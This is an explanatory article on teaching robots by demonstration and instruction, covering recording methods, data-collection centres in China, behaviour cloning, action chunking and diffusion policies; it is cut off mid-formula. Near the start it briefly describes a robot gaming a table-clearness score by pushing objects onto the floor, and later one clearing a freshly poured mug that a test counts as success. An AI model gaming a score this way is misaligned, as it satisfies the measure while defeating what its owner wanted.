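# Teaching robots by demonstration and instruction: what it can and cannot capture

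## Teaching a robot by showing and telling

Imitation learning is a group of methods for teaching a robot a task by recording a demonstrator who can already do it and fitting a model to the recordings. The demonstrator is usually a person but can also be another controller. Engineers use these methods for robot arms, humanoid robots and self-driving cars. Other names for them include learning from demonstration, programming by demonstration and apprenticeship learning. In a smaller body of work, a person teaches the robot more as a schoolteacher would, by correcting it while it works, instructing it in words, or scoring its attempts.

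The alternative to teaching a robot is to program it, which is still the sensible choice for much factory work. If a machine moves the same part between the same two points all day, an engineer can supply the coordinates. Programming is harder for skills that people have but cannot describe. Hardly anyone can say how far their fingers open as they reach for a mug's handle, or how they know that the grip will hold. Motion-planning software can compute a path for the arm, but a person still has to enter goal positions and points to pass through, and enter them again when somebody moves the furniture. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2020) argues that the case for demonstration is most compelling when somebody can perform a behaviour but nobody can easily script it or define it as a quantity for the machine to maximise. Defining that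 quantity can be harder than it seems. If a camera measures how clear a table is, a robot could get a perfect score by pushing everything on to the floor.

Demonstrations also help a robot search for a movement that works. An arm with seven joints can move in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of them useless. Billard, Calinon and colleagues (2008) point out in *Robot Programming by Demonstration* that the robot can start its search from one good example and use a bad one to rule out some of the possible movements.

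### A mug, a table and a dishwasher

The owner of a household robot with two arms and a camera might want it to move a mug from the kitchen table to the dishwasher. She could steer its arms through the job fifty times by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation, while its sensors record.

At every instant the robot receives an *observation*, which is the data from its sensors, such as the camera image, the joint angles, and perhaps the force at the fingertips. This gives an incomplete picture of the kitchen. The image may show the mug but not the inch of cold coffee inside it. The *action* is the command sent to the motors at that instant, such as a new target angle for each joint and a width for the gripper. A *demonstration* is the record of one whole run, usually a list of observation-action pairs. At ten pairs a second, a thirty-second run yields 300 pairs, and fifty such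 runs yield 15,000.

Training has to produce a *policy* from these pairs, the rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. Ravichandar and colleagues write it as a function, π : X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible actions. Today the function is usually a neural network.

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as the attempt to approximate the expert's own policy from such data, and points out how little each data point contains. In its example, a recording of a vehicle at a crossroads contains the choice, "turn right", but not whether the driver's preference for turning right was eighty per cent or a hundred. Similarly, the owner's recordings contain the paths her hand took to the mug, but not the other paths she would have thought just as good. *Reinforcement learning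 for imitating constrained reaching movements* (Guenter, Hersch and colleagues, 2007) starts from the same observation, that a demonstrator shows only some of the ways to do a task.

*Reinforcement learning*, which comes from a different tradition, trains a robot by trial and error to earn more *reward*. A reward is a number that scores an outcome and so defines success, such as one point for a mug in the rack and minus ten for a broken one. The robot tries something, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more reward.

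### Showing, correcting, telling, practising

The owner has four ways to teach her robot, and most working systems mix them. They carry different things from teacher to pupil.

Demonstrations convey things that are hard to put into words, such as timing, grip and the curve of an approach. Robots also learn quickly from them because each recorded moment includes the action to take, whereas reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of steps. But a robot that learns only from demonstrations is unlikely to do the job better than its teacher. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that the method does not generally aim to surpass the teacher, though some recent variants do.

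Correction begins once the robot acts, and it requires a person to watch. If the robot reaches for the wrong side of the mug, the owner can take over the controls or record a new example from that awkward position. These examples are useful because they cover situations that result from the robot's own mistakes, which a skilled demonstrator seldom gets into.

Telling a robot "Leave the blue one alone" takes a second and can convey what might otherwise take dozens of recordings, provided the robot can connect the words with the objects. That requirement used to be a serious limitation and is now less of one. In September 2026, researchers from Stanford and the California Institute of Technology presented a small humanoid robot that ran on the AI model GPT Astra. According to Heute's *KI-Roboter räumt selbstständig die Küche auf*, the robot explored a kitchen, built a spatial memory of it and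 tidied it on command, putting the coffee on the kitchen island and the empty boxes in the rubbish, with no training data for that room. Parts of the video run at fifty times normal speed, and the tidying still looks slow. The instruction was enough to specify the task, but it did not make the robot more fluent at carrying it out.

In reinforcement learning, the robot practises against a score. It can find solutions that the teacher never showed, including better ones, but it needs a score that matches what the owner cares about and a great many attempts, some of which will break mugs. A demonstration can shorten the practice. In Schaal's *Learning from Demonstration*, a humanlike robot arm learned to balance a pole in a single trial after watching a person do it for thirty seconds. But pole balancing is a nearly linear problem, which makes the mathematics easier, and every learning method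 Schaal examined gained from a demonstration on such problems. On nonlinear problems in general, a demonstration made learning much faster only for the method that built a model of the task's dynamics.

### Turing's child machine and the factory robots

The idea of teaching a machine came before any robot that could be taught. Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation, and estimated that about sixty programmers might write the program in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again.

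Turing first considered teaching the machine with punishments and rewards. It would become less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment and more likely to repeat whatever led up to a reward, a method now called reinforcement learning. He had taught a simple machine a few things this way, but thought his methods too unorthodox to count as a success. He also saw that if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. Picking one letter out of twenty-six takes about five yes-or-no answers, so a child who knew no English would need some five thousand answers for a poem of a thousand letters. Turing therefore wanted to add "unemotional" channels, above all a language in which the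 teacher could give orders.

In 1950, Turing had already described teaching a machine by telling it things and by having it practise against a score. He did not include showing it a movement to copy, and could hardly have done so, since his machine would have no legs and possibly no eyes. He also expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil, while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. That is a fair description of anyone who trains a neural network on recordings today.

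According to Billard and colleagues, teaching robots by demonstration began in manufacturing at the start of the 1980s, as a way to cut the cost of programming robots by hand. An operator steered the arm through the job, and the system stored the position of the gripper, the forces on the object, and the locations of the target and the obstacles. Software then reduced the recording to key points and joined them with simple straight moves. Because no two human runs are alike, it also translated the runs into if-then rules with symbols such as "close-to" and "grasp-object". Engineers had to define these symbols numerically in advance, including the distance at which one thing counted as close to another, so the rules could describe a demonstration only in terms the engineers had already chosen.

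This symbolic work lost momentum in the late 1980s, around the time a group at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to steer a van from a human driver's example. Later work was more statistical. Researchers recorded a household task, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher, several times under slightly different conditions and treated whatever stayed constant as essential to the task. This inference is reasonable, but it can go wrong because something may stay constant by accident. If all fifty of the owner's runs take place in the morning, daylight stays constant along with the mug, and the robot may treat both as essential.

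In *Robot learning from demonstration*, Atkeson and Schaal (1997) had a humanlike robot arm learn to swing a hanging pendulum up until it stood on end. Mimicking a person's demonstration was not enough, even for this one task with a single goal. The robot succeeded by using the demonstration to learn a reward function, an estimate of what the person was trying to achieve, and using its own repeated attempts to learn a model of the task. A planner computed a policy from the reward function and the model. Another component learned directly from success and failure at the task, which made up for errors in the model.

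In *Using Humanoid Robots to Study Human Behavior* (2000), Atkeson, Hale and colleagues hoped to program robots the way we "program" other people. They had by then got a robot to keep a ball in the air with a racket. In 2008, Billard and colleagues thought that demonstration might soon fulfil its promise of faster learning and of robots that lay people could teach at home.

### What the owner never said

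Fifty good recordings of a mug going into a dishwasher leave many questions unanswered. Does the mug have to be empty? Whose is it, and has that person finished with it? Is it the hand-painted one, which the dishwasher would ruin? Are the dishes already in the rack clean, so that adding a dirty mug would spoil the load? If a child reaches for the mug as the gripper closes, should the robot let go, hold still or pull back?

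These are *unspecified variables*, features of the task or its setting that matter, or may come to matter, but that the demonstrations do not settle. Demonstrations miss them for different reasons. Ownership doesn't show up on camera. Fragility may be visible, but the owner happened to use the same sturdy mug every time. The child never came into the kitchen during the recordings, so the recordings don't show how to respond to one. In most of these cases the owner knows what she would want, but the question did not come up. She also couldn't record every missing case, because even a few such facts combine into more situations than anyone would sit down to demonstrate.

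A human helper would fill many of the gaps from a lifetime of experience in other kitchens. Robots have less experience to draw on, at least of touch and movement. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that language models learned from existing text, but no existing data records the best way to grip a cup. The article describes a company, Tau, whose staff clean homes cheaply by remotely controlling humanoid robots. Tau takes the value of the resulting data into account when it sets its prices.

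Other firms want the customer to do the teaching. In September 2026, Flourish Robots opened orders for a $3,555 robot. The company says that after an owner uses a phone to demonstrate a chore, such as loading the dishwasher, the robot learns it in thirty minutes. Digital Trends' *Flourish 1 promises to learn household chores in 30 minutes* notes that the announcement omits how many demonstrations this takes and how the robot handles changes afterwards. The second omission matters more to a buyer because kitchens change every day.

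### Three questions to keep apart

Even repeating a demonstration requires a decision about what to repeat. In *Imitation Learning*, a university lecture, Toussaint (2024) distinguishes moving along a similar path from reproducing the effect. The path matters when a robot is learning to wave, but with the mug it is the effect that matters, and a robot that replays the path exactly will miss the mug if it has been moved ten centimetres to the left. Companies now report that their robots can do long stretches of real tasks. Sunday trains its home robot, Memo, on recordings from people who wear sensor gloves, and claims that in the company's own demonstration Memo cleared a dinner table into a dishwasher by itself, including the wine glasses. For its home trial in autumn 2026, Sunday had Memo concentrate on a single chore, laundry.

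Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its machines in thirty homes where they had not trained, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. They completed 56% of the trials, counting only finished tasks, Market Business News reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version without prior training on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The figures are the company's own, but the comparison is useful because Figure kept the task-specific recordings and the other training conditions the same. Broad recordings of people evidently help a great deal in unfamiliar surroundings, though the robots still failed more than four in ten trials.

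A robot can score well on the other two questions and still not pursue what its teacher wanted. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert acts from learning why. For example, a robot might get any mug in any kitchen safely into the rack, including the mug of tea that its owner poured a minute ago. A test that counts mugs in the rack would record this as a success. Turing thought of learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and expected that a very large number of solutions would do so. "Clear every mug" and "clear the mugs that people have finished with" both satisfied the owner in all fifty runs, so she won't know which one she taught until somebody leaves a full mug on the table.

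## How demonstrations are recorded, and what the recording leaves out

The owner of the household robot recorded her fifty runs by remote control. She could instead have pushed the arm through the job by hand, carried a gripper of her own, worn a suit full of sensors or simply filmed herself. These methods keep different parts of what she did. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, put this in a formula:

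(s, a) ~ φₓ(π_H(s), ρ)

Here π_H is the person's own policy, what she would do in situation s, ρ is how the surroundings respond, and φₓ is the effect of recording method x. A learning algorithm receives only the pairs of situation and action that come out of φₓ, not π_H itself. For example, a joystick makes it easy to move in straight lines, so joystick recordings contain many straight lines whether or not the person's hand would have moved that way.

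### Working through the robot's own arm

In hand-guiding, or kinesthetic teaching, the motors cancel the arm's weight while a person moves the arm through the task. The robot logs the position and angle of its gripper, and how wide the gripper is open. The log contains no actions, because the motors received no movement commands. Li and colleagues therefore put the objects back and had the robot replay the path. At each instant, they calculated the action by subtracting the robot's current pose from the recorded one, a = p_demo − p. The replay also gives camera images without a human hand in the way, but it means doing every demonstration twice.

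The subtraction works while the arm moves through the air but can fail when the arm has to push. One of the researchers' tasks was to press the top of a hand sanitiser bottle. The recording shows how far down the top went, but a robot that aims for exactly that height may hardly press at all, since its controller pushes hard only if the target lies beyond the surface. The first replay failed, so the researchers added the leftover error to the commands and replayed them, which dispensed the sanitiser but made the movements jerky. A force sensor would help only if it could separate the teacher's forces from those of the task. *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022) notes that the teacher's hand adds forces to the readings and makes them useless for learning.

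Teleoperation avoids this problem because the robot's motors do the work and software can log their commands. The person might move a *leader arm* (a copy of the robot that the real one follows) or a virtual-reality controller whose motion the gripper copies. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, points out that the data closely match what the robot can do, since the robot did it. But every hour of recording requires a robot and a person, the control is clumsy, and, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data is useful.

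The control device also affects the demonstration. *U-ARM* (2025) reports that operators using a low-cost leader arm took 39% less time than with a handheld game controller but succeeded slightly less often, because the leader arm also passes on their small slips. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught three tasks by hand-guiding, joystick and hand gestures, and the recordings were then replayed. The joystick was best for picking up a peg, with 99% of replays successful, compared with 88% for hand-guiding. Wrapping a cable took 24 seconds to demonstrate by hand-guiding and 65 by joystick, and only 58% and 53% of the replays worked, respectively. The replays took place under the same conditions as the demonstrations, so they test the recordings and not what a policy could learn from them.

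Most teleoperators feel little or nothing of what the robot touches. One remedy is to send forces back to the leader arm. Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics*, explain that such a system can store the operator's force and position together. But the operator must work through a machine with its own dynamics, which can interfere with skilled movement.

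### A gripper without a robot

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) records demonstrations without a robot. The demonstrator carries a 3D-printed gripper with a trigger and a wide-angle camera. The gripper's parts cost $73, and the camera and its accessories cost $298. The camera saves motion-sensor readings in the video file, and software uses them to reconstruct the gripper's path. Markers on the gripper's fingers show how far they are open. The robot trained on these recordings has the same camera in the same place, so its images look much like the recorded ones.

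Demonstrations are recorded without a robot arm, so a person can move the gripper along a path that a given robot's joints cannot follow. The software has to filter out these runs. The recording also has no lag, whereas a robot's cameras and motors can lag by up to hundreds of milliseconds, so Chi and colleagues compensate by sending commands early. The gripper has no force sensor, but its soft fingers squash as they close on an object, so the width of the opening gives an indirect measure of grip force. The camera faces forward from the wrist, so it might record only the mug while the owner glances over her shoulder at the dishwasher.

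The trigger and gears in such a device also blur what the hand feels. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FOMI*, replaced them with a scissor-like mechanism that passes between 49% and 65% of the force at the jaws directly to the handles. Across four contact-heavy tasks, people collected demonstrations about 29% more efficiently with it than with the best rival device. When the device was used to teleoperate a robot, the gain was about 18%, but feel cannot explain that gain because the handles transmit no contact forces in that mode. Even in the robot-free mode, the device records images, poses and gripper commands but not the forces that help the person make a better recording. *RUMI* (2026) describes a handheld device that captures one of these forces during teleoperation. Once the robot's gripper makes contact, the device turns the operator's squeeze into a measured force command.

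### A human hand is not a gripper

Suppose a robot's owner lifts a mug with two fingers through the handle and a thumb on top. Her robot has two flat jaws that can't reproduce this grip, so someone has to decide which jaw movement counts as equivalent. Roboticists call this the *correspondence problem*. It also arises from differences in reach, strength, joint limits and viewpoint. Hand-guiding and teleoperation mostly avoid it because the person works with the robot's body, and a handheld gripper leaves only the arm's movements to be matched. With motion capture and video, engineers have to deal with the whole problem.

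Motion capture records how a person's joints move. People's Daily's *Lab meets real world at China's robot "vocational school"* (2026) describes operators who wear data gloves and a suit and need no robot. Tsuji and colleagues think motion capture preserves skill well because no machine hampers the performer. But it mainly records positions. Researchers have to build sensors into the tools or gloves to record forces as well, and measure muscle activity to learn how stiffly someone held an arm. Even a perfect record of the movement would produce different results on a robot with different dynamics. A robot hand with more joints can reproduce human motion less crudely. The exoskeleton platform in the People's Daily article maps human motion onto 65 independent robot movements, 42 of them in the hands.

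Video is the cheapest source of demonstrations, but it leaves out the most. A film of someone clearing a table shows the hand moving toward a mug, but it has no action labels, the commands a robot's motors would receive. Chi and colleagues list two common ways to infer them. Software can estimate the hand's pose in every frame and map it onto the robot, or researchers can combine the films with recordings from a real robot, where the actions are known, and train a model to predict the missing ones. Either way, the policy then learns from estimated actions. Contact forces are hard even to estimate, since a loose grip on a mug can look the same as a tight one. Tsuji and colleagues note that cameras cannot measure these forces directly and that the hand often hides the point of contact.

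### Brooks on touch

Two of the best-known makers of humanoid robots are relying on video to train their robots. Figure plans to transfer skills to its robots from everyday video of people, and Tesla has reportedly had workers wear five-camera rigs while folding T-shirts. Rodney Brooks predicts in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that this will fail. He has built robots for decades, at MIT and at the companies that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot.

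Robot makers hope to repeat the success of neural networks that learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data. Brooks argues that all three successes depended on human help, because engineers had first prepared the data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, using techniques from the telephone network. Image networks have a structure borrowed from studies of the visual cortex in animals. Language models start by cutting text into common fragments. Much of this preparation relies on older technology for storing and transmitting sound, pictures and words. No such technology exists for touch, so he thinks a company that trains on video is collecting the wrong data.

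Brooks then has to show that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He points to two videos from Roland Johansson's lab at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table and takes four times as long, even though she can see normally and still feels the forces in her muscles.

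The match experiment is good evidence that touch makes people quick and sure, but weaker evidence that a machine cannot learn without it. The woman did eventually light the match, though she had learned to handle matches when she could feel with her fingertips. Brooks says that he picked his studies somewhat at random and is not presenting a comprehensive case. He also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids.

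Brooks describes a promising attempt at MIT to record touch, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers move with the wearer's, and their touch sensors feed the recording while the wearer feels resistance at the joints. Tsuji and colleagues list a touch dataset with three million paired images from 12,000 touches on 195 objects, made with sensors that convert the dent in a soft surface into a picture. This weakens the claim that nobody can store touch, at least for a patch of fingertip. But the dataset records robot arms touching objects, which is very different from a person doing something skilful, and Tsuji and colleagues say that tactile sensors remain rare outside research, partly because they wear out.

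Some skills may not need touch in the recording. Shen and colleagues trained policies on camera images, poses and gripper commands alone, and report high success rates on their four contact-heavy tasks. This counts against the strong version of Brooks's claim, but not against his wider claim about machines that can match human hands at everything hands do, because the robot had only a two-jawed gripper. In one of the two demonstration modes, people could also feel what they were doing, which supports his view that touch matters, even if only to the teacher. Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, on which tasks may need touch. Folding towels needs little force at the wrist and a precision of one to three centimetres, and a camera can show whether the grasp worked. One of Holson's harder tests is for a robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

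### China's robot schools

Robot recordings are scarce compared with the text used to train language models. Potter says GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or word fragments, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that some 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Open X-Embodiment, which pools 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, contains just over a million recordings. The DROID dataset contains 350 hours of recordings made by 50 people at 18 laboratories. Carmakers can record their customers' driving, but very few people already do their housework by controlling a robot.

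Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, estimates in The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work* that the world has several hundred thousand hours of usable, high-quality recordings of physical interaction. He thinks practical robots will need at least tens of millions of hours. Yao also runs a company that sells data services, and how much data robotics requires is an open question.

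China is using labour to try to close the gap. Interact Analysis, a market research firm, counted at least 90 centres for recording and training humanoid robots as of the end of April 2026, of which 64 were operating and the rest were planned or under construction. Yicai Global's *China Has Over 70 Embodied AI Training Centers, Report Says* (2026) cites a later report, co-issued by the state-linked China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, that put the number in operation at more than 70 by the end of June, with another 46 on the way. The two counts may use different definitions of a centre, but they are similar in scale.

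In Wuhan, 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms, serving steamed buns, wiping tables and folding clothes. Other employees watch the footage and label every few seconds of it with phrases such as "extend arm". The programme's manager says in Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026) that the site produces about 100 usable hours a day. If all 70 trainers work a full shift, each usable hour takes more than five and a half hours of their time, not counting labelling. At this rate, Wuhan would record as many hours as DROID contains in four days. But 64 centres working at Wuhan's pace every day of the year would need over four years to reach ten million hours, the bottom of Yao's range.

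*Domestic reboot* (Hou, 2026) describes the largest centre, in Beijing's Shijingshan district, which has 100 robots and nearly 200 human teachers. Its general manager, Zhu Kai, claims 29,000 hours of data a year and a 99% pass rate for individual recording tasks. The technical director of Leju Robotics, which owns a third of the centre, says in People's Daily's *China's humanoid robot training centers multiply as sector gains momentum* that one robot can generate about four hours of data a day. At that rate, 100 robots would pass 29,000 hours in 73 days, so either the robots record far less than they could or the annual figure excludes much of what they record.

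The reported results are more limited. Four of the first thirty robots at the robot school in Hangzhou moved into jobs after more than two months, according to *Out of the robot classroom* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried by Guangming Online. One guides visitors round a museum, one gives tours of the school, one inspects a Nestlé workshop and one plays the piano in South Korea. None of these jobs is a household chore like those the trainers in Wuhan record.

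There is little independent evidence on whether the recordings produce better robots. Emirates247 reports that even leading researchers and engineers in data collection are unsure whether the technical gains will come. It also cites an estimate by Bernstein, a research firm, that sales for data collection made up about a fifth of China's humanoid shipments in 2025. The centres therefore help the manufacturers, whether or not the recordings improve the robots. In The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data*, Zhu says that fewer than 5% of the humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026 can do practical work on a production line. Zhu, whose centre produces training data, blames a shortage of good data.

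Most of this training is unlike school, because the robot makes no decisions and so makes no mistakes for a teacher to correct. An operator moves it, and engineers later train a model on the pooled recordings and load it onto the robots. One trainer in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, said that just picking something up took more than 1,000 repetitions. The Hangzhou base is more like a school, because companies also test and refine robots there. Emirates247 notes that data from one robot are hard to reuse on another with different parts, which is the correspondence problem again, this time between two machines.

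### Good and bad demonstrators

The number of hours recorded is a poor measure of a set of demonstrations if some demonstrators are much better than others. In the 2021 study known as robomimic, Mandlekar and colleagues examined what matters when robots learn manipulation from recorded human demonstrations. Li and colleagues cite it, along with later work, to support the view that a policy's performance depends largely on the quality of the data.

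They measure quality in two ways. One is consistency, whether the demonstrator does similar things in similar situations. For every recorded moment, they find the K other moments when the arm's state was most similar, average the actions taken there, and calculate how far the recorded action is from that average:

action variance = (1/|D|) Σ (a − ā_K)²

where D is the set of recordings, a is the recorded action and ā_K is the average over the neighbours. A low value means that the recordings seldom contradict each other. The other measure is diversity, or how widely the recorded states are spread. The two pull against each other, since somebody who repeats one perfect movement is very consistent and shows the robot almost nothing of what lies to either side. Neither measure takes the camera images into account, so a hundred runs with the same mug and a hundred with different mugs could get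 the same score.

Hand-guided recordings were more consistent than teleoperated ones on the two tasks that needed no strong push, while teleoperated recordings were generally more diverse. Li and colleagues therefore mixed the two kinds, and the best policies trained on mixtures did 20% better on average than those trained on one kind. Mixing is easy and sensible, but the evidence for it is slight. The training data came from a single demonstrator, and the researchers mixed recordings for only two tasks. On one of them, turning a glass upside down, the mixture succeeded in 75% of trials and hand-guiding alone in 70%, a difference of one trial out of the twenty run for each policy.

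Vanc and colleagues found that successful demonstrators moved smoothly, avoided needless corrections and seemed to plan the whole task before they touched the robot. Runs with a lot of hesitation or repeated turning of the gripper were less likely to replay well, and people who repeated a demonstration usually did better the next time. But replay is bound to favour smooth runs, because it reproduces every hesitation and cannot react to anything. A policy that has to react on its own may learn more from an untidy run in which a mug slips and the demonstrator recovers it.

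## Turning recordings into behaviour

The owner's fifty runs contain 15,000 pairs of observation and action. The simplest way to turn them into a policy is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a neural network to output the recorded action when given the matching observation. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call it the foundational approach to imitation learning in the deep learning era, and much later work extends it or tries to fix its problems.

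The policy assigns a probability to each action the robot might take, given what it observes. Training searches for the policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

maximise over θ:  Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ)

Here oᵢ is the i-th recorded observation, aᵢ is what the owner did at that moment, and θ is the network's weights, the millions of adjustable numbers inside it. Multiplying 15,000 probabilities would usually give a number too small for a computer to store, so the formula adds their logarithms instead, and the same weights maximise both the sum and the product. A policy scores well if its actions match the owner's, whether or not they would get the mug into the dishwasher rack.

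### One training step

In the simplest case, the network outputs one number for each joint. The training software picks a batch of recorded moments at random, perhaps 64 of the 15,000, and feeds their camera images and joint angles through the network. For one of these moments, the network outputs an elbow angle of 47 degrees, but the owner's command was 42. The error is 5 degrees, so the squared error is 25. For every weight, the software calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the squared error across the batch, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After this change, the same image might produce 46.9 degrees. The software then draws another batch and repeats the process, often hundreds of thousands of times.

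Squared error follows from the log-probability formula under one assumption. Suppose the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width σ, centred on the network's output f(o). Then

log π(a | o) = −(a − f(o))² / 2σ² + constant

and the weights that make the recordings most probable are the ones with the smallest squared error. The bell curve looks harmless, but it has only one peak. It assumes that each situation has one right action and that people merely scatter around it.

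### Half left, half right

Suppose half of the demonstrators steer 20 degrees left round an obstacle and the other half steer 20 degrees right. The network receives the same image in both cases and has to output a single angle, m. If left counts as negative, the average squared error is

½(−20 − m)² + ½(20 − m)² = 400 + m²

The error is smallest when m = 0, so the best fit steers straight into the obstacle. Going straight gives an error of 400, while either of the turns that people made gives 800.

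For any set of actions recorded in the same situation, the mean minimises the squared error. With n actions, the average squared error is L(m) = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − m)², and its slope, dL/dm = −(2/n) Σ (aᵢ − m), is zero only when m is the mean. More data won't help, because a million evenly divided drivers have the same mean as two. If 60% of them go left, the mean is 4 degrees to the left, which probably still hits the obstacle. Absolute error is no better when the drivers are evenly divided, since every angle from −20 to 20 degrees gets the same score.

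Averaging demonstrations helps when people follow roughly the same path, because it smooths out hand tremor, but it causes problems when they choose between distinct ways of doing something, as they often do. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a robot to turn a mug upside down with its handle pointing left. The demonstrations included forehand and backhand grips, small adjustments along the way, and both grasps and pushes, which would probably average into a motion that does neither.

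### Keeping both routes open

One remedy is to have the network output several bell curves, with a weight for each. For the obstacle, the network could put half the probability around −20 and half around +20, with almost none in between. The robot would then draw its action from this *mixture*. But somebody has to choose the number of curves in advance, and Chi and colleagues note that mixtures are sensitive to tuning and can collapse onto one option.

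Another remedy is to divide the range of actions into bins and have the network give each bin a probability. If steering runs from −45 to 45 degrees in bins of 5 degrees, the network chooses among 18 bins and can favour two that are far apart. But bins are coarse, and the number of combinations grows quickly with each added joint. Seven joints with 18 bins each have about 612 million combinations. Some models avoid handling all the combinations at once by predicting one number after another, as a language model produces words, but this makes it hard to control a robot at high frequency.

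Both remedies can represent two routes at a single instant. But a robot acts many times a second, and if it draws a new action each time, it may turn left, then right, then left again. In Chi and colleagues' test of pushing a T-shaped block, an earlier method that used bins failed to keep to one side.

### Action chunks and the ALOHA robot

An *action chunk* is a short sequence of future actions that the policy predicts at once and the robot carries out before the next prediction. The robot therefore chooses a side once per chunk instead of at every instant. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a chunking method called ACT and a rig called ALOHA, which costs less than $20,000 and lets a person teleoperate two robot arms with a pair of leader arms.

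ALOHA records the joint positions of the leader arms as actions, not those of the arms that do the work. When a gripper presses on something, it cannot reach the position the leader commands, and the gap between the two determines how hard its motors push. The recorded actions therefore include some information about the operator's force, even without a force sensor. The hand-guided recordings of the sanitiser bottle lacked this information.

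A run lasts 8 to 14 seconds, or 400 to 700 steps at fifty commands a second. From four camera images and the current joint positions, ACT predicts the next k target positions for all 14 joints, including the grippers. Zhao and colleagues varied k in simulation, on two tasks with both human and scripted demonstrations. The policies succeeded in 1% of trials on average with k = 1, which means no chunking, and in 44% with k = 100. Success fell slightly at k = 200 and k = 400, where the robot carries out most of the task without using new camera images.

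With longer chunks, the policy makes fewer decisions, so mistakes have fewer chances to compound. Longer chunks also help when the operator pauses. If an operator stops to think for a second, the recording contains fifty moments in which the right action was to stay still. A policy that predicts one step at a time can learn from these that a stationary arm should remain stationary, and the robot may then freeze. A chunk that covers the whole pause also includes the movement that ends it.

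To smooth the joins between chunks, ACT can predict a new chunk at every step and average its predictions for the same instant, weighting them by exp(−m·i), where i = 0 is the oldest prediction and m is a constant. This raised success by 3.3 percentage points. Averaging is safe only if the overlapping chunks follow the same route.

ACT has another way to handle variety in the demonstrations. During training, an extra network reads the recorded actions and condenses the style of the run into a few numbers, z, which the policy receives along with the joint positions and images. If z indicates which way the operator did the task, the policy doesn't need to average the different ways. A penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard bell curve centred on zero, which limits how much information z can carry about the recorded actions. On the robot, the extra network is removed and z is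 always set to zero, so the policy acts in one typical style. When ACT was trained without z, success in the simulated tasks dropped from 35.3% to 2% with human demonstrations but hardly changed with scripted ones. The script always did the same thing in the same situation, so the comparison is good evidence that variety is much of what makes human demonstrations hard to learn from.

### From noise to an action

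Diffusion policies borrow a technique from image generators. In a training step, the software takes a recorded chunk A, picks a noise level k and adds random noise ε of that size to every number in the chunk. The network receives the noisy chunk, the observation O and the level k, and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error

(ε − ε_θ(O, A + ε, k))²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction.

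To act, the robot's software starts with a chunk of random numbers and removes the noise in stages:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α(Aᵏ − γ ε_θ(O, Aᵏ, k) + fresh noise)

Here α and γ are constants that engineers set for each stage. The small amount of fresh noise also shrinks on a schedule. After the last stage, the numbers form a chunk that resembles the recorded chunks. The robot carries out the first part, looks again and starts over. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight steps before looking again worked best on most of their tasks. They trained with 100 noise stages but used only 10 on the real robot, and those 10 took a tenth of a second on a graphics card.

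The loss is again a squared error, but it doesn't bring back the averaging problem, because the network sees the noisy action as well as the image. In the obstacle example, the recorded turns are −20 and +20 degrees. Suppose the noisy angle is 5 degrees to the right. If the noise has a standard deviation of 40 degrees, this angle is very weak evidence about which turn it came from, and the best squared-error guess at the original is about 1 degree, close to the useless average. With noise of 10 degrees, the best guess is 15 degrees, and with noise of 5 degrees it is almost exactly 20. The formula is 20 tanh(20x/σ²), for a noisy angle x and noise σ. As the noise shrinks, the action moves towards one of the recorded turns. A different random start could send it towards the other. Since the network removes noise from the whole chunk together, all the steps in it can follow the same route.

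*Flow matching* pursues the same idea along a straighter path. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, blend a recorded chunk with noise,

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

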